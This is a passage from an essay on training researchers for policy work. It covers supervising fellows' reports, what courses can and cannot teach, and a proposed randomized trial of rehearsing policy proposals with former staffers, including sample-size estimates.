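If fellows exaggerate in reports to a funder, junior staff may do the same with a boss who decides on their promotion. A supervisor could discuss meetings with officials separately from performance reviews, and ask what the official did rather than how the meeting went. Asking again two weeks later would show whether any promised introduction had happened.

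A supervisor can also send two people to important meetings, as ControlAI usually does, so that one can watch the official while the other talks. When a draft goes out for comment, the supervisor can ask each reviewer for two reasons why it will fail. Most people find that easier to answer honestly than "What do you think?" The evaluation of the first British cohort recommended giving each fellow two main contacts, because civil servants change jobs often. Researchers outside government could sensibly keep two contacts in each office they deal with.

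### What training can teach

Courses can teach how the institutions work. TechCongress (2026), which places technologists in congressional offices, gives its fellows three weeks of orientation on how bills become law, how memos shape policy and how to navigate the committees. In Britain, a fellow and a training provider developed a board game called Churn, in which players try to make policy while ministers are reshuffled and priorities change.

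But courses may leave out what newcomers need. In *Learning outcomes and evaluation metrics for training researchers*, Akerlof, Schenk and colleagues (2025) surveyed and interviewed the leaders of 12 of Virginia's 13 science policy programmes. The programmes mostly aimed to teach communication and the policy process. The academic literature recommends teaching the legal limits on lobbying and how to decide at the outset what one wants to achieve, but none of the leaders mentioned either.

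People can also know what to do without being able to do it. In the Connecticut experiment, the trainees' scores rose by about a quarter of a point or less, and people who hadn't taken the course improved almost as much. In UConn Today's *Testing the Success of Their Communication Class, Scientists are Surprised* (2021), Rubega said the trainees had clearly learned the theory of good communication but couldn't necessarily put it into practice. One of the teachers added that nobody masters a complex skill in six months.

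In *Speaking about science*, Clarkson, Houghton and colleagues reported a more hopeful result for a student-led course at the University of Washington, where outside reviewers thought trainees had improved. However, the study compared students before and after the course. The Connecticut course would also have looked slightly useful by that method, but its gain disappeared when trainees were compared with untrained people.

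Both studies tested talks for the public, which are easier to film than a negotiation with a committee, but their results still suggest a rough division between what a course can teach and what takes practice. A course can teach a newcomer which committee handles a subject, what an appropriations request contains and what "on background" means. Telling a polite refusal from a real obstacle, or knowing when to give up a clause, seems to need repeated practice with someone who will point out mistakes. Experience without such feedback may only make people more confident.

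### How to test a check

Nobody seems to have tested any of these checks separately. Akerlof and colleagues count more than 170 American programmes that train researchers for policy work, and know of only one that has evaluated its effects by experiment, the programme in the Crowley trial. Only half of the Virginia leaders said they assessed outcomes, and only two programmes did so in depth.

Other evaluations rely on praise or avoid looking for faults. An evaluation of TechCongress did not set out to look for weaknesses, and some of its suggested corrections are in a separate, confidential report. In *Science Policy Fellowships Making Major Impact*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, a former California legislator praises the state's fellowship from personal experience. In *Engaging Scientists in Science Policy* (2025), former fellows of a Canadian programme that ended in 2023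 call for rigorous evaluation.

A training programme could test the rehearsal fairly cheaply. Every participant would write a one-page proposal on a set subject. A randomly chosen half would rehearse it with a former staffer and then revise it, while the others spent the same time revising alone. Three other former staffers, who didn't know which participants had rehearsed, would check every proposal for serious faults, such as a missing request, an appeal to the wrong committee or a claim that goes beyond the evidence. Agreeing on a list of faults beforehand should reduce the kind of disagreement that Rubega and colleagues found among viewers.

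Participants would then write a second proposal on a new subject without help. If the half who had rehearsed did better only on the first proposal, the former staffer had corrected their drafts without teaching them much. The other half could rehearse afterwards, so nobody would miss out.

The number of participants needed depends on what the programme is meant to measure. These figures use the usual formula, with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, and the rates are guesses.

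| Outcome | Without the check | With the check | Participants needed in total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The page has a serious fault | 50% | 25% | About 110 |
| An office takes a tangible step, such as an introduction | 20% | 30% | About 580 |

Only the first outcome is realistic for a single programme, and a trial that waited for governments to adopt proposals would probably have to be even larger. The Horizon Institute for Public Service aims for 100 to 150 participants a year in its part-time programme for people entering AI policy, according to its early 2026 job advertisement, *Program Director (Career Accelerator)*. At that size, the programme could run the trial in about a year. TechCongress placed 15 fellows in January 2026 and would need more than seven years at that rate.

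Rating 220 pages three times each, at 20 minutes per rating, would take about 220 hours. Participants might also share what they had learned, as the British fellows did in their WhatsApp groups, which would make the rehearsal look less useful than it was. The programme could reduce this by collecting both proposals within a few days.

Testing a whole fellowship this way would be harder. The fairest method would be to draw lots among suitable applicants, but in the British scheme 15 of the 49 advertised places had only one applicant and five had none.

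A page without serious faults can still fail in Congress, so a good result wouldn't show that rehearsals change policy. But if an hour with a former staffer doesn't even reduce the faults that other former staffers can see, the programme should probably spend that hour on something else.
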